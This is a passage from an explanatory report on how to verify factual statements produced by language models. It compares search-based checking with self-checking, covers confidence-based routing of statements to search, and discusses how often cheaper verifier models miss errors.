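Much of the problem was poor evidence. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best retrieval method were good on all five quality measures, which included whether a passage covered the right patients and whether it directly supported or contradicted the statement. Huang, Dai and colleagues give the example of a statement that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours. A passage may give the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, so the judge has to assume a weight to compare the doses.

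In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), searches often returned fragments that were each too incomplete to settle a claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* describes judges that accepted outdated pages, which is a particular risk for statements about things that change.

### When self-checking is the reasonable choice

Privacy is one reason to check without a public search. A hospital may not want to send details from a patient's record to a search engine, but a model on its own computers can check the text there. This works for general medical claims, but a claim that a patient's blood glucose was 9 in March can only be confirmed from the record, because no model learned it in training.

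Self-checking also makes sense when no suitable reference is available, since a model can still detect contradictions within the text. But if a fact is so obscure that no document mentions it, the model probably hasn't learned it either. A search is clearly better for events after the model's training, because the model has no memory of them.

If an open model is available and there is a lot of text to check, a probe is probably the better first check, provided it was trained on similar text. Another reason to check more than the model's output is that a model may repeat the same false claim. Where an error could harm someone, the results above suggest that search alone isn't safe enough either. Huang, Dai and colleagues recommend sending uncertain, high-stakes statements to a medical expert.

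### Letting the model decide what to look up

A self-check can select which statements to verify with a search, as *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends, rather than give the final verdict itself. This avoids running a resource-intensive search on every statement.

With the invented gliclazide scores from the start of this report, a threshold of 0.28 would cut the searches from ten to five and still check all three false statements.

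EAVer directly tests this idea, because it uses confidence ratings to choose which groups to search for. On FaStFact-Bench, the ratings cut searches per answer almost in half, from 7.65 to 4.10, while macro-F1 rose from 72.2% to 74.1%.

The ratings were only a rough guide. On the other test set, EAVer's final verdicts were right for 85.1% of high-confidence statements, 67.3% of medium-confidence ones and 80.4% of low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that low-confidence statements often contain unusual names that make good search terms. Statements that seem familiar can lead to vague searches. For example, one search returns both 1921, the year of Einstein's Nobel Prize, and 1922, the year he received it.

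Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, use two signals instead of a stated confidence. Certainty is normally the difference between the model's probabilities for True and False. To measure consistency, they have the model explain a statement twice, once assuming that it is true and once assuming that it is false, and a classifier estimates how strongly the explanations contradict each other:

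consistency = 1 − average probability of a contradiction

One example is the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that knows the capital is Canberra will say so whether it is told to assume the claim is true or false, so its explanations agree. A model that doesn't know may argue for whichever side it was told to assume.

| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Answer without searching | Search for the point on which the explanations conflict |
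| Low certainty | Have the model name what it is missing, then search for that | Search repeatedly and reassess |

With GPT-4o, this method had a higher F1 for false claims than FIRE, an earlier method that uses the model's stated confidence to decide when to search. The scores on the three test sets were 0.62 against 0.58, 0.68 against 0.63, and 0.76 against 0.66. When certainty was high but consistency was low, searching for the disputed point also worked better than a general search on all three sets.

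But a model that has firmly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital would be both certain and consistent, so the method would accept the false claim without a search.

A search can't find errors that the first screen misses. Suppose 20 of 100 statements are false, and the screen flags 70% of the false statements and 10% of the true ones, roughly like the best probes. The search then checks 14 false and 8 true statements. If it identifies 65% of the false ones, the combination finds about 9 of the 20 errors with 22 searches. Checking every statement would find 13 errors with 100 searches.

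A second check can also cost more than it is worth. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) used a cheap checker to compare statements with supplied documents and sent the least certain 29.9% to a leading model. This cost 61 times as much as using the cheap checker alone and raised accuracy by only 0.83 percentage points, which could be due to chance. However, the combined system accepted 19.2% of unsupported statements, down from 23.2% with the cheap checker alone.

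Wrong answers from stronger models are harder to catch. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o mini check math solutions by Qwen models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model but 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. On harder problems, GPT-4.1, a stronger checker, accepted only about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions, but it rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong. These rates are for math problems and could be quite different for factual statements.

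A self-check's own verdicts can't show what it misses. In one experiment by Rajput and colleagues, the verdicts implied an error rate of about 3% in the answers that users would receive, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Anyone who uses a self-check to choose which statements to look up should therefore also look up a random sample of the statements it accepts.
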